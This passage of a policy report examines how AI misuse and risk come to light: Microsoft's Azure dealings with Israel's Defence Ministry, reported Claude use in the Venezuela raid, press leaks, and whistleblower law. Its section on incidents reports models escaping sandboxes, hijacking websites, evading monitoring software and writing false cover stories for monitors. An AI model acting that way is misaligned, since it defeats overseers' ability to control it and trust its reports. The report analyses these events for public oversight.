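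The 2025 drafts of two California bills addressed the quality of auditors. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency from January 2027 before carrying out the audits it covered, and would have given the public a way to report an auditor's misconduct. SB 813 would have let private bodies approved by the state certify models, and would have given developers who volunteered for certification some protection in court. Rules like these could make reviewers more trustworthy, but neither draft required developers to undergo an audit. Illinois will require large developers to do so starting in 2028.

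## Two military uses that came out through the press: Azure in Israel and Claude in Venezuela

Outside reviewers such as METR examine how a company builds its models, not what its customers do with them. Reporters were the first to report, in 2025, that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud and, in early 2026, that the American military had used Claude in its raid on Venezuela. Microsoft eventually confirmed part of the Israeli story from its own files. As far as is publicly known, nobody has produced a record that would confirm or refute the Venezuelan story.

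### How the Azure story came out

In January 2025 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, working with the Guardian, published an investigation based on leaked commercial records from Israel's Defence Ministry and files from Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary. +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft* reports that dozens of army units had bought services on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, including Unit 8200, which intercepts communications like the US National Security Agency. By March 2024 the army's monthly use of Azure's AI services was 64 times its level before the war in Gaza. Translation made up about half of the AI use in the war's first year, and OpenAI's GPT-4 about a quarter. The ministry had also paid $10 million for 19,000 hours of help from Microsoft's engineers.

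These figures showed which services the army had bought but not how it used them. The reporters noted that about a third of the purchases were for systems cut off from the internet. They could infer from this that combat or intelligence work was a more likely use than administrative work such as payroll, but the figures did not confirm it.

People who had worked with the systems explained what the army used them for. In *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, an Associated Press investigation from February, Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025) quoted internal company data on the army's usage and interviewed an Israeli intelligence officer. He told them that the army used Azure to compile, transcribe and translate phone calls, texts and audio messages gathered through mass surveillance. Officers could then cross-check the results with the army's own targeting systems. Microsoft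 declined to comment.

Three months later, on 15 May, Microsoft (2025) announced the results of a review in which it had interviewed dozens of employees, assessed documents and hired an outside firm for more fact-finding. It said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that the Israeli ministry had broken its terms of service. Biesecker, Burke and Mednick (2025), in *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war*, describe the statement as apparently the company's first public acknowledgement of its deep involvement in the war. Microsoft did not name the outside firm or release its report, and did not answer when the journalists asked whether the reviewers had consulted the Israeli military.

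Microsoft explained that it cannot see software that customers run on their own servers and devices, or the Israeli government's cloud operations, which other companies supply. Both limits are real, but neither applies to the surveillance that the intelligence officer had described to the Associated Press in February, because he said it ran on Azure.

### The report of 6 August and the second review

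On 6 August the Guardian and its two partners published a much more specific account. It drew on leaked internal Microsoft documents and 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*. Unit 8200 had moved recordings of millions of calls from Gaza and the West Bank into a separate area of Azure that Microsoft's engineers had helped to build. The unit's commander had won the support of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, at a meeting in late 2021. By July 2025 the Israeli military was keeping about 11,500 terabytes on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, equivalent to roughly 200 million hours of audio, though it was unclear from the documents how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the army had used the recordings to plan airstrikes. Several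 others insisted the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

Microsoft replied that it had never known of any such surveillance, that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, and that Nadella had attended the meeting for only ten minutes. After publication, the Israeli army said that Microsoft was not working with it on storing or processing data and never had been. The army's statement is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft found seven weeks later.

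In 2022, officials in Israel's Justice and Finance ministries worried that lawsuits abroad over suspected human-rights violations could force cloud companies to hand over stored data. They seem to have taken the risk of forced disclosure in Europe more seriously than any European regulator did at the time.

On 15 August Microsoft announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling with help from a technical consultancy. The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland alleging it facilitated mass processing* (2025) describes internal screenshots, supplied by whistleblowers, that purport to show how Microsoft helped Israeli officials transfer huge surveillance files out of Europe. The transfer allegedly began on 7 August, eight days before the review was announced, after Microsoft had greatly raised the limits on how much data the ministry's accounts could send at a time.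 The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, argues that the transfer effectively concealed evidence from European authorities. Microsoft replied that customers own their data, that the customer chose to move it, and that the move had not impeded its investigation.

Microsoft's last point is plausible because the company never meant to open the recordings, and its invoices and emails stayed where they were. But the transfer mattered a great deal for any regulator or court that might have wanted the recordings themselves.

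On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the reviewers had found evidence supporting "elements of The Guardian's reporting", including information on the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions as a result. It continued to sell the ministry other services and to provide cybersecurity support to Israel. According to GeekWire, The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud. GeekWire was still waiting for a response from Amazon.

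### What Microsoft could have known earlier

Smith said that nobody had looked at customer content. The reviewers had used Microsoft's business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. To bill its customers, a cloud company has to measure how much each one stores, in which region, and which AI services it uses. Reviewers can compare those measurements with a newspaper's claim that a particular ministry is keeping an enormous archive in the Netherlands, and they can read what employees wrote to one another about the project. They cannot tell from billing records that the files are phone calls, which is probably why Microsoft confirmed only "elements" of the story.

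So customer privacy is a good reason for Microsoft not to listen to the recordings, but it did not prevent the company from finding enough evidence to cut off a government customer. Microsoft already had the same kinds of record in May, when it reported finding nothing. It must have had some of them for years, since the collaboration began after the 2021 meeting.

Smith thanked the Guardian because some of its sources were outside Microsoft and had information that the company could not access under its privacy commitments. That was true of the Israeli officers who knew what was in the files, but the Guardian also had Microsoft's own documents. According to +972 Magazine, internal papers from 2023 estimated that the partnership would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. The Guardian reported that the unit had told Microsoft it intended to move up to 70% of its data to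 Azure, including secret and top secret material. Microsoft's privacy commitments would not have prevented headquarters from asking what an interception agency planned to do with that much storage.

Headquarters may not have known the answer. One intelligence source said that executives of the Israeli subsidiary received clearer indications than their American colleagues. According to the source, Unit 8200 was not supposed to tell them exactly what the data was, but they knew that it was audio and that the army had run out of room for it. In May 2026 the head of Microsoft Israel, Alon Haimovich, left after an internal investigation. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* attributes the investigation partly to a claim that local managers had not been fully open about how the Defence Ministry used Microsoft's systems. Several managers in the subsidiary's governance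 department also left. Microsoft declined to respond to the report.

Microsoft completed its review in early June 2026, according to Arab News' *Microsoft to tighten human rights controls* (2026). Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* leaves the September findings unchanged and promises five improvements. The company will check national-security contracts more carefully before signing them, review how existing policies apply when circumstances change, give staff better guidance, expand the ways they can raise concerns, and examine how it manages employees' security clearances in certain countries. The last item suggests, but does not prove, that secrecy obligations to the customer had kept some employees from telling head office what they knew.

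The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* points out that the summary does not mention the departures in Israel and that nobody examined the contents of the data. None of the five improvements commits Microsoft to publishing a list of its military customers or Covington's full report.

I suspect the first review failed mostly because of its question.

A reviewer will find little in the invoices about whether a cloud service harmed anyone in Gaza, but could use the billing system to make a short list of the military customers that store the most data in Europe, and then look into why they do.

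### Claude, Palantir and the classified network

In November 2024, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announced that American defence and intelligence agencies could use Claude inside Palantir's software, hosted on Amazon's cloud in an environment accredited for secret information. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that Anthropic also held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first leading developer to put its models on classified government networks.

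American forces captured Nicolás Maduro on 3 January 2026, and the reports about Claude appeared about six weeks later. Axios reported that Claude was then the only model from a major developer available on the classified systems used for the military's most sensitive work, including communications during operations. That makes the reports plausible whether or not Palantir was involved. The military had previously used Claude to analyse satellite imagery and intelligence.

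If the request did go through Palantir, an analyst would have typed it into Palantir's software, which would have passed it to a copy of Claude on the classified network and displayed the answer. Any log would most likely have stayed with the military or its contractor. Anthropic would have known about the sale, and perhaps roughly how much the customer used Claude, but would have had no ordinary way to read the request. Its employees would also have needed security clearances and a reason to see the operation's files.

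A person familiar with the discussions nevertheless told Axios that Anthropic was confident the military had complied with its usage policy in all cases. Anthropic's public statements do not make clear whether it could see what the military was doing. If it could not, its confidence must have rested on assurances from the Pentagon or from partners. If it could, it could have confirmed or denied the story but did not.

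### What Anthropic asked, and what followed

A senior administration official told Axios that Anthropic had asked whether the military used its software in the raid, and had implied that it might disapprove. Anthropic denied this. Its spokesperson said it had not discussed the use of Claude for specific operations with the Pentagon, or with partners such as Palantir "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters".

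These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. The official did not say who asked the question or who received it, and Anthropic's denial does not rule out a technical conversation with Palantir. A remark in such a conversation could have sounded like an objection by the time it reached the Pentagon. Emails or meeting notes might show what was said, but neither side has published any. The official's wording also did not confirm that the military had used Claude.

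According to the official, the question alone was enough for the Pentagon to reconsider the relationship. A supplier that risks its contract by asking how an army used its product has a good reason not to ask, and it can then truthfully say it doesn't know.

Anthropic and the Pentagon were already arguing about terms. Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to give military users access without many of the safeguards that apply to ordinary customers. Anthropic refused to drop its two restrictions, and on 27 February President Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that they would remove the company from the federal supply chain. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a significant supply-chain risk. The Pentagon's chief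 information officer then gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in work for the department.

Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached different results under different statutes. On 27 August a federal district court in California set aside the designation made under a defence procurement law. That law defines a supply-chain risk as sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and the court held that openly enforcing the terms of a contract did not meet this definition. The judge also found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

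On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the other statute, which covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product's design or operation. Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but does not ban Claude from the rest of the government.

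The lawsuits put the contract dispute and the Pentagon's reasons on the public record. Both rulings depended on Anthropic's restrictions, so neither court had to establish what Claude did in Venezuela. The appeals court's reasoning may also make military use harder to check. If limits built into a model can make its developer a supply-chain risk, the developer has a reason to put them only in the contract. It would then need records of use to tell whether the customer is obeying them.

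### What official sources reveal

Anyone can look up federal contracts on USAspending.gov, which typically gives the supplier, the agency, the amount, the dates and a short description. The Pentagon's entries appear after a 90-day delay, and classified contracts do not have to appear at all. The Pentagon itself announced its agreement with Anthropic in July 2025, along with similar ones with Google, OpenAI and xAI, so the commercial relationship was never secret. A contract record shows that an agency has bought access to a model, but not which unit used it or for which operation.

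The database can also miss the developer altogether. When the Pentagon buys software from Palantir, it lists Palantir as the contractor. Contractors must report many of their direct subcontracts, but federal procurement rules exempt general supply agreements that serve several contracts at once. A licence for a model that Palantir builds into its standard products could easily fall under that exemption.

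The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency. It does not cover a private company's own files, and agencies can withhold properly classified material and confidential business information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court made the business exemption easier to use by ruling that companies do not have to show that disclosure would cause them substantial competitive harm. An agency can also refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists, which is the most likely response to a request about software used in a commando raid.

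Agency inventories of AI uses look more promising. A 2020 presidential order required federal agencies to list their AI uses every year, and Congress put the requirement into law in 2022. The 2024 inventories covered more than 1,700 uses, and included each one's purpose and whether the agency had developed the system itself or under contract. A journalist can learn from them that a benefits office uses software to sort claims, and ask good questions about it.

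But the Defense Department does not have to publish an inventory of its individual AI uses, the intelligence agencies are exempt, and other agencies can leave out their national-security systems. In a framework issued in October 2024, the Biden administration told military and intelligence agencies to keep a yearly inventory of high-impact uses, but for officials rather than the public. The military has obvious reasons not to tell an enemy which system analyses its radio traffic, but those reasons are weaker grounds for withholding the total number of uses, or the names of suppliers whose contracts the Pentagon has already announced.

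Congress's armed services and intelligence committees can obtain classified information through closed hearings and demands for documents. A federal statute also requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees in writing within 48 hours of an operation abroad to capture a particular person, but it does not require the notice to list the software used. The statute behind Anthropic's exclusion does require notice to Congress, so lawmakers have a clearer right to learn that the Pentagon has stopped using a supplier's AI than that it used the AI in a raid. Committee members usually cannot repeat what they learn in closed hearings.

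Israel offers outsiders even less. Its freedom of information law does not apply to the army's intelligence branch, which includes Unit 8200.

### Who held the records, and who could demand them

| | Azure in Israel | Claude in Venezuela |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts and bills | Microsoft and Israel's Defence Ministry | The Pentagon, Anthropic and possibly Palantir |
| Customer content | Unit 8200, on Microsoft's servers in Europe | Probably the military or a contractor, on a classified network |
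| Knowledge of the purpose | Unit 8200 and, according to one source, Microsoft executives in Israel | The military and possibly Palantir |
| Authorities that could ask | European data-protection regulators | Congressional committees and the Pentagon's inspector general |
| Duty to tell the public | None apparent | None apparent |
| Official confirmation | Partial, seven weeks after the August report | None |

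Microsoft knew that it was selling to Israel's Defence Ministry, and Anthropic knew that it was selling to the Pentagon, so rules that make cloud companies verify their customers' identities would have changed little in either case. Outsiders did not know what the products were being used for.

Without insiders, both stories would probably have come out later or not at all. A Palestinian whose call the army recorded could not have discovered that the recording was in a Dutch data centre, and a Venezuelan soldier could not tell which software was used in planning the attack. Some of the most important sources on Azure were Israeli intelligence officers, whom a law protecting employees of AI companies would not cover. Even with insiders' help, the public learned of the Azure archive more than three years after engineers began building it.

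European law did allow one authority, the data protection regulator, to request records from Microsoft. The EU's AI Act exempts purely military systems, but Microsoft also has duties under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. Article 30 requires a company that processes personal data for customers to keep a record listing each customer, the categories of processing and any transfers outside the EU, and to show it to the regulator on request. Under the European Data Protection Board's guidelines, this duty applies to a processor based in the EU even if its customer is not. Microsoft could argue that a foreign army's intelligence work falls outside the regulation, though that would be hard to argue for data stored in the Netherlands.

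So the Irish Data Protection Commission, which oversees Microsoft in Europe, could probably have asked years earlier for a list that included the Israeli ministry. It might not have learned much, because the ministry's entry could have said only "cloud storage", which is a category of processing. The regulator would also have needed a reason to pick one military customer out of a very long list. If a processor believes that a customer's instructions break data-protection law, the regulation requires it to tell the customer, not the regulator.

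In December 2025 the Irish commission confirmed that it was assessing the Council for Civil Liberties' complaint. The maximum fine is 4% of worldwide turnover, or about $11 billion based on Microsoft's latest annual revenue at the time. The complaint included internal screenshots from Microsoft employees, and The Irish Times reported that these whistleblowers were willing to explain them to the regulator.

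## What employees revealed and how the law protects them

The whistleblowers in the Irish complaint against Microsoft were willing to explain their screenshots to a regulator. In autumn 2026, insiders at OpenAI and Anthropic mostly talked to reporters, usually anonymously. Three of the resulting articles described things neither company had published.

### Tens of thousands of incidents

On 26 September, the Axios article *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of recent cases of models misbehaving. Models had escaped test environments, hijacked websites, set up message boards and tried to get around the software that monitors them. Mother Jones pointed out that OpenAI had disclosed only six instances of "unexpected or concerning behavior" ten days earlier.

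The figure came from unnamed sources, and Mills does not say how many sources there were or whether any of them provided a document. OpenAI's spokesperson discussed the company's pause in training, and Sam Altman wrote on X that its review had been slower than he would have liked. The article quotes nobody at either company confirming or disputing the figure, so readers had no way to check it.

They also could not tell exactly what it counted. An incident was apparently any case in which a model took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, including failed attempts. Some of the tests were deliberate efforts to make a model misbehave, and most incidents were not known to have caused real-world harm. It is also unclear what counts as one incident. The Hugging Face breach could be one incident, about 700 (one for each agent that took part) or more than 17,000 (one for each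 logged action).

The count also comes without the total number of test runs. Mills reports that Anthropic and other companies carry out hundreds of thousands of runs, or more. Thirty thousand incidents would be an alarming one in ten if there were 300,000 runs, but three in a thousand if there were 10 million.

Anthropic had published a more useful kind of number that week. According to the system card for its Claude Opus 5.5 model, the model tried to escape its sandbox, the closed-off test environment, in 1.5% of runs. The company stressed that these were adversarial experiments in which the model could not solve the task without escaping. Multiplying the 1.5% by all of Anthropic's test runs would be a mistake, because in most tests a model can presumably finish the task legitimately.

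The rate from Anthropic's July review was about 350 times lower, at six runs out of 141,006, or roughly 0.004%. The July figure counts runs that were part of real break-ins, while the system card counts attempts in a test that rewarded them, so the difference doesn't show that Opus 5.5 was 350 times more dangerous than the earlier models.

### The emails to OpenAI's executives

Three days later The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had warned top executives months before the company's models broke out. In emails, they had said that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. According to the article, which DT Next reprinted, executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the company could release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security measures in response.

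This changed the account OpenAI had given in August. The company had said that news of the agents' message board did not reach its leaders. The emails, which concerned a more general weakness, did reach them.

This article was better sourced than the Axios one because its reporters had seen messages as well as talked to people. But it paraphrases the emails and does not date them, so readers can't tell how specific the warnings were. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company took such concerns seriously, had internal channels for them, and recognised "a need to move faster". In his published remarks, he did not dispute that the emails exist.

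Outsiders could check some of the supporting material because the security researchers in the article gave their names. A company called Hacktron found a way into OpenAI's systems in July that could have exposed employees' Slack messages. OpenAI's security chief called the effort "pretty sad", then apologised, and the company paid Hacktron $6,500. Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a security nonprofit, said that his team's report of a serious flaw made no progress until he contacted people he knew at OpenAI. These accounts make it more plausible that the company was slow to act on security warnings, but they are not evidence about the emails. The newspaper also disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

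Warnings that came true are easy to find afterwards, so judging the executives fairly would require knowing how many warnings they received and how many they acted on. They acted on at least one. The day before the article appeared, OpenAI announced that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised security concerns.

An investigator could settle most of this quickly, because emails have dates and recipients. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was serving his subpoena on OpenAI at about the same time.

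### Fears about unreleased models

The third article is the hardest to check. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published on 24 November, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. In tests, these models had been difficult or impossible to contain, and some had hidden their reasoning or written a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders wanted the companies to keep such models for internal use, and others wanted training to stop.

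The models' abilities were already partly public. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. No similar public evidence supported the claims about control. The sources did not identify the models that had deceived their monitors, describe the tests or say how often they had done so.

Neither company denied the story in the statements Axios printed. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company. That is close to agreeing with the employees about the danger, though not about whether the company was handling it well.

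Two dozen sources are too many to dismiss as one person's grudge, but they are not a representative sample, since the companies employ thousands of people and the most worried have the most reason to talk. Representative Greg Casar of Texas said that Americans deserved to hear from the employees directly, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*.

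If a formal risk assessment covered the employees' fears, California's Office of Emergency Services should already have received an internal-use summary of it. Otherwise, the office would have learned of the fears from Axios.

### Whom California protects

SB 53 also protects employees who speak up, but only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That covers safety researchers, but probably not most of the engineers who build the models or the account managers who know what each ministry bought. It doesn't cover contractors. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility.

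A covered employee can go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The second condition again uses the law's very high threshold for catastrophic risk. Someone at OpenAI who saw an agent reach the internet in May 2026 would have had trouble meeting it.

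The law forbids developers from retaliating against employees for these reports or using contracts to block them. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

Large developers must also run an internal channel that covered employees can use anonymously. The company must update the employee who made a report every month on its investigation, and tell its officers and directors about the reports at least every quarter, except those a report accuses. Briefing directors might have helped with the emails at OpenAI, because the board would have seen the warnings. However, anonymity offers little protection when only four people have seen a test result.

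From January 2027, the attorney general must send the legislature and the governor an annual summary of employees' reports, with the details anonymised and combined. The reports are exempt from public-records requests. Outsiders could learn whether anyone uses the channel even if they saw only the total number of reports.

California's general whistleblower law protects employees outside SB 53's definition if they report a suspected violation of law, including a violation of SB 53, to a government agency or a superior. They are not protected for warning about a danger that is legal.

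### New York and the federal bill

New York's general labour law covers that gap better. Section 740 protects employees, former employees and individual contractors who reasonably believe that an employer's activity breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They can tell a supervisor or a public body, though they must usually try to alert the employer first. Illinois has had a similar standard in its general whistleblower law since January 2025, although *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) treats New York as the exception among states.

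No federal statute specifically protects AI employees. Anthropic's staff gained protection under an older law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, when the company listed its shares in 2026. Congress passed the act after the Enron accounting scandal to protect employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud, among other purposes. It could protect an employee who thinks a filing misstates how fast AI is speeding up research, but not one who thinks a model is dangerous and that investors already know all they need to.

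The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the U.S. Congress with senators from both parties, would go further. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job, who report a violation of federal law connected with AI or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Sayidali and colleagues consider the protection for reporting dangers the bill's most important feature, because many of the risks that worry insiders are not yet illegal. The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law protecting government employees, and they note that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe.

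The bill separately protects reports of an "AI security vulnerability", but the definition covers only lapses that could let somebody steal or otherwise acquire the technology. A report about a model that escapes by itself would be protected only if the escape counted as a danger to public safety.

Under the bill, an employee who suffers retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor, and could seek a jury trial in court if the department had not decided within 180 days. Remedies include reinstatement and double back pay. The procedure and burdens of proof come from an airline whistleblower law. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that the bill, unlike the SEC's programme for securities fraud, offers no reward for a report.

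The bill was still pending in early November 2026. Grassley had tried to pass it in late September by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. In June, he and Senator Chris Coons had offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, but the Senate failed in July to open debate on its version of that bill, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. A third set of protections was part of the Great American AI Act, a draft that was split into 11 bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of them had reached the House floor by mid-September.

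Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse. Democrats won both chambers in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the incoming committee chairs are promising to investigate AI companies. Employees who cannot rely on a statute may soon at least have a committee willing to hear from them.

### The European rules

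The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects more people, including employees, freelancers, contractors' staff, shareholders, trainees, job applicants and former workers. Since 2 August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. A company with 50 or more workers must have an internal channel, but a person can report directly to an authority. If the employer then harms that person, the law presumes retaliation until the employer proves otherwise.

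The AI Office opened its own reporting tool in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a model provider can use it to send documents anonymously, in any official EU language. Officials can ask them follow-up questions through a secure inbox, which makes the tool more useful than a one-way tip line.

Unlike SB 53 and the federal bill, the directive also protects some people who go to the press. Broadly, they must first have reported the matter and not seen appropriate action in time, or have good reason to think that the danger is imminent or that an authority would retaliate or do nothing. The directive covers only breaches of law, so it does not protect someone who reveals a lawful danger. This limit matters less in the EU than it would in America, because ignoring a serious warning could itself breach a provider's duty under the AI Act to reduce systemic risks.

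National laws put the directive into effect. An employee in Dublin or Paris can use them, but it is much less clear that an engineer in San Francisco could rely on them against an American employer.

### Contracts and trade secrets

Until 2024, OpenAI pressured departing employees to stay quiet by putting equity they had already earned at risk. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, risked losing nearly $2 million in equity because he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns.

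SB 53 and the federal bill both respond to this history. SB 53 bars developers from using contracts to stop covered employees from making reports it protects, and the federal bill would prevent anyone from signing away the rights it grants. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, describes restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements as a continuing deterrent to speaking with the government.

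Trade-secret law is less of an obstacle than many employees may fear. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects a person from trade-secret claims for giving a secret to a government official or a lawyer, in confidence and solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. So a researcher could confidentially send Bonta's office a test log as evidence that a developer had broken SB 53, even if the log was a trade secret. Employers are supposed to mention this immunity in confidentiality agreements.

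The immunity does not cover reports of dangers that are lawful or disclosures to a newspaper. It also refers only to trade-secret law, so an employer might still sue for breach of contract. A worried employee would be wise to consult a lawyer first, which the same statute allows.

### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

None of these American laws clearly protects someone who talks to an outside assessor. This gap mattered at the start of October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face breach. He wrote that OpenAI told him he was dismissed because of how he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. He also wrote that talking to METR was his job. Balesni denied leaking intellectual property, according to The Indian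 Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

OpenAI responded that the three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said its investigation had found more than their open letter described, and that the firings "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". The company did not publish the evidence.

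Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company needs to stop staff from sharing its secrets without permission, and it may have good reasons not to discuss a dismissal in public. But the researchers also said they had been warning the company that it was losing the ability to monitor how its models reason. If they had warned their superiors of a danger serious enough for SB 53 to cover, the law would protect that warning, and OpenAI might have to prove in court that it would have dismissed them anyway. Their conversations with METR would be harder to defend, because METR is neither an authority nor part of the company.

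Whoever is right, the dismissals give other employees a reason to tell assessors less, and an assessor's work relies on staff who answer questions freely. Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that the dismissals exposed the risk of leaving companies to regulate themselves.

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* points out that American labour law also protects two or more workers who act jointly over their working conditions, even without a formal union. This protection can extend to speaking to reporters. It may not cover disclosures about a model's behaviour, which is not obviously a working condition, although the post argues that safety staffing and whistleblower policies are. It also argues that skilled researchers are so hard to replace that a company would hesitate to dismiss a dozen of them,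 even if the law allowed it.

### What leaks can and cannot do

Leaks reveal matters that no reporting threshold covers, and they can do so before any harm occurs. SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to disclose the employees' emails, and neither it nor the EU's AI Act requires a company to publish its staff's fears or its lobbying. Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* describes a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately. By his account, the bill would have barred states from requiring safety plans or incident reports.

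Leaks are a poor basis for routine supervision, though, because the source chooses what to reveal and the reporter chooses which parts to publish. The two Axios articles reported a count and a fear, but not the denominator or test result readers would need to assess them. Companies whose staff are loyal, frightened or few will look safer than companies whose staff talk, so the press may know most about OpenAI and Anthropic partly because their employees are unusually willing to speak. Leaks can also make a company restrict what its staff may see, which would leave fewer people able to notice the next problem.

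Employees who disclose information face personal consequences that a regulator requesting a document does not. Even under a good law, an employee who wins a retaliation case may spend years on it and have trouble finding another job in a small industry.

Whistleblowing is easier to defend as a complement to mandatory reports than as a replacement for them, because each makes the other more effective. An employee who knows that an internal-use summary is materially false can report a violation of SB 53, which is much safer than reporting a worry. The state office could not have spotted the error alone. A regulator with the power to demand records also needs someone to tell it which ones to request. The two employees at OpenAI could have told an official exactly which emails to ask for.

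A legal duty to report also takes some of the burden off individual employees. If OpenAI had been required to report what its team saw in late May, nobody on the team would have had to risk their career to tell the state.

The federal bill would protect a researcher who told an agency that a model was dangerous, but it would not require the developer to have filed anything that the agency could compare with the researcher's account.

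## Drug trials and medical devices: from hidden test results to public registers

Drug regulators can check an insider's warning against a company's own filings, because a company that wants to sell a medicine has to submit its trial results, including the bad ones. For a long time these filings did little for doctors and patients, because regulators kept unpublished results confidential and companies published the favorable ones. The antidepressant paroxetine became the best-known example, and it helped persuade Congress to require results in a public register, where anyone can see whether a trial's results are missing.

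### Paroxetine and the New York lawsuit

GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sold paroxetine as Paxil in the United States. In 1998 staff at a company that later merged into GSK wrote an internal paper on two trials in depressed adolescents. Paroxetine had done no better than a placebo (a dummy pill) in one trial, Study 329, and worse than the placebo in the other. The Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that New York officials later cited company documents about releasing the more positive results "to minimize any potential negative commercial impact". In 2001 a psychiatric journal published Study 329 as evidence that the drug was safe and effective for adolescents. No American regulator had approved the drug for that age group, but doctors could still prescribe it.

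British regulators warned doctors in June 2003 not to give paroxetine to anyone under 18, because trial data linked it to suicidal behaviour. That October, the New York attorney general's office asked GSK for all its studies of the drug. A Canadian medical journal obtained the 1998 paper and reported on it in March 2004. On 2 June 2004 the attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GSK for "repeated and persistent fraud". Dyer (2004), in *GlaxoSmithKline faces US lawsuit over concealment of trial results*, called the suit the first of its kind by an American public authority. Spitzer alleged that the company had conducted at least five studies in young people and published only one, according to CNN/Money's *Spitzer sues Glaxo over Paxil* (2004). Doctors prescribed the drug to children two million times in 2002, according to his office.

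The British warning and New York's request both came before the leaked paper appeared in print, so the missing trials would probably have come to light without it. The leak mainly provided evidence of motive. Even so, the first official warning came about five years after the internal paper was written.

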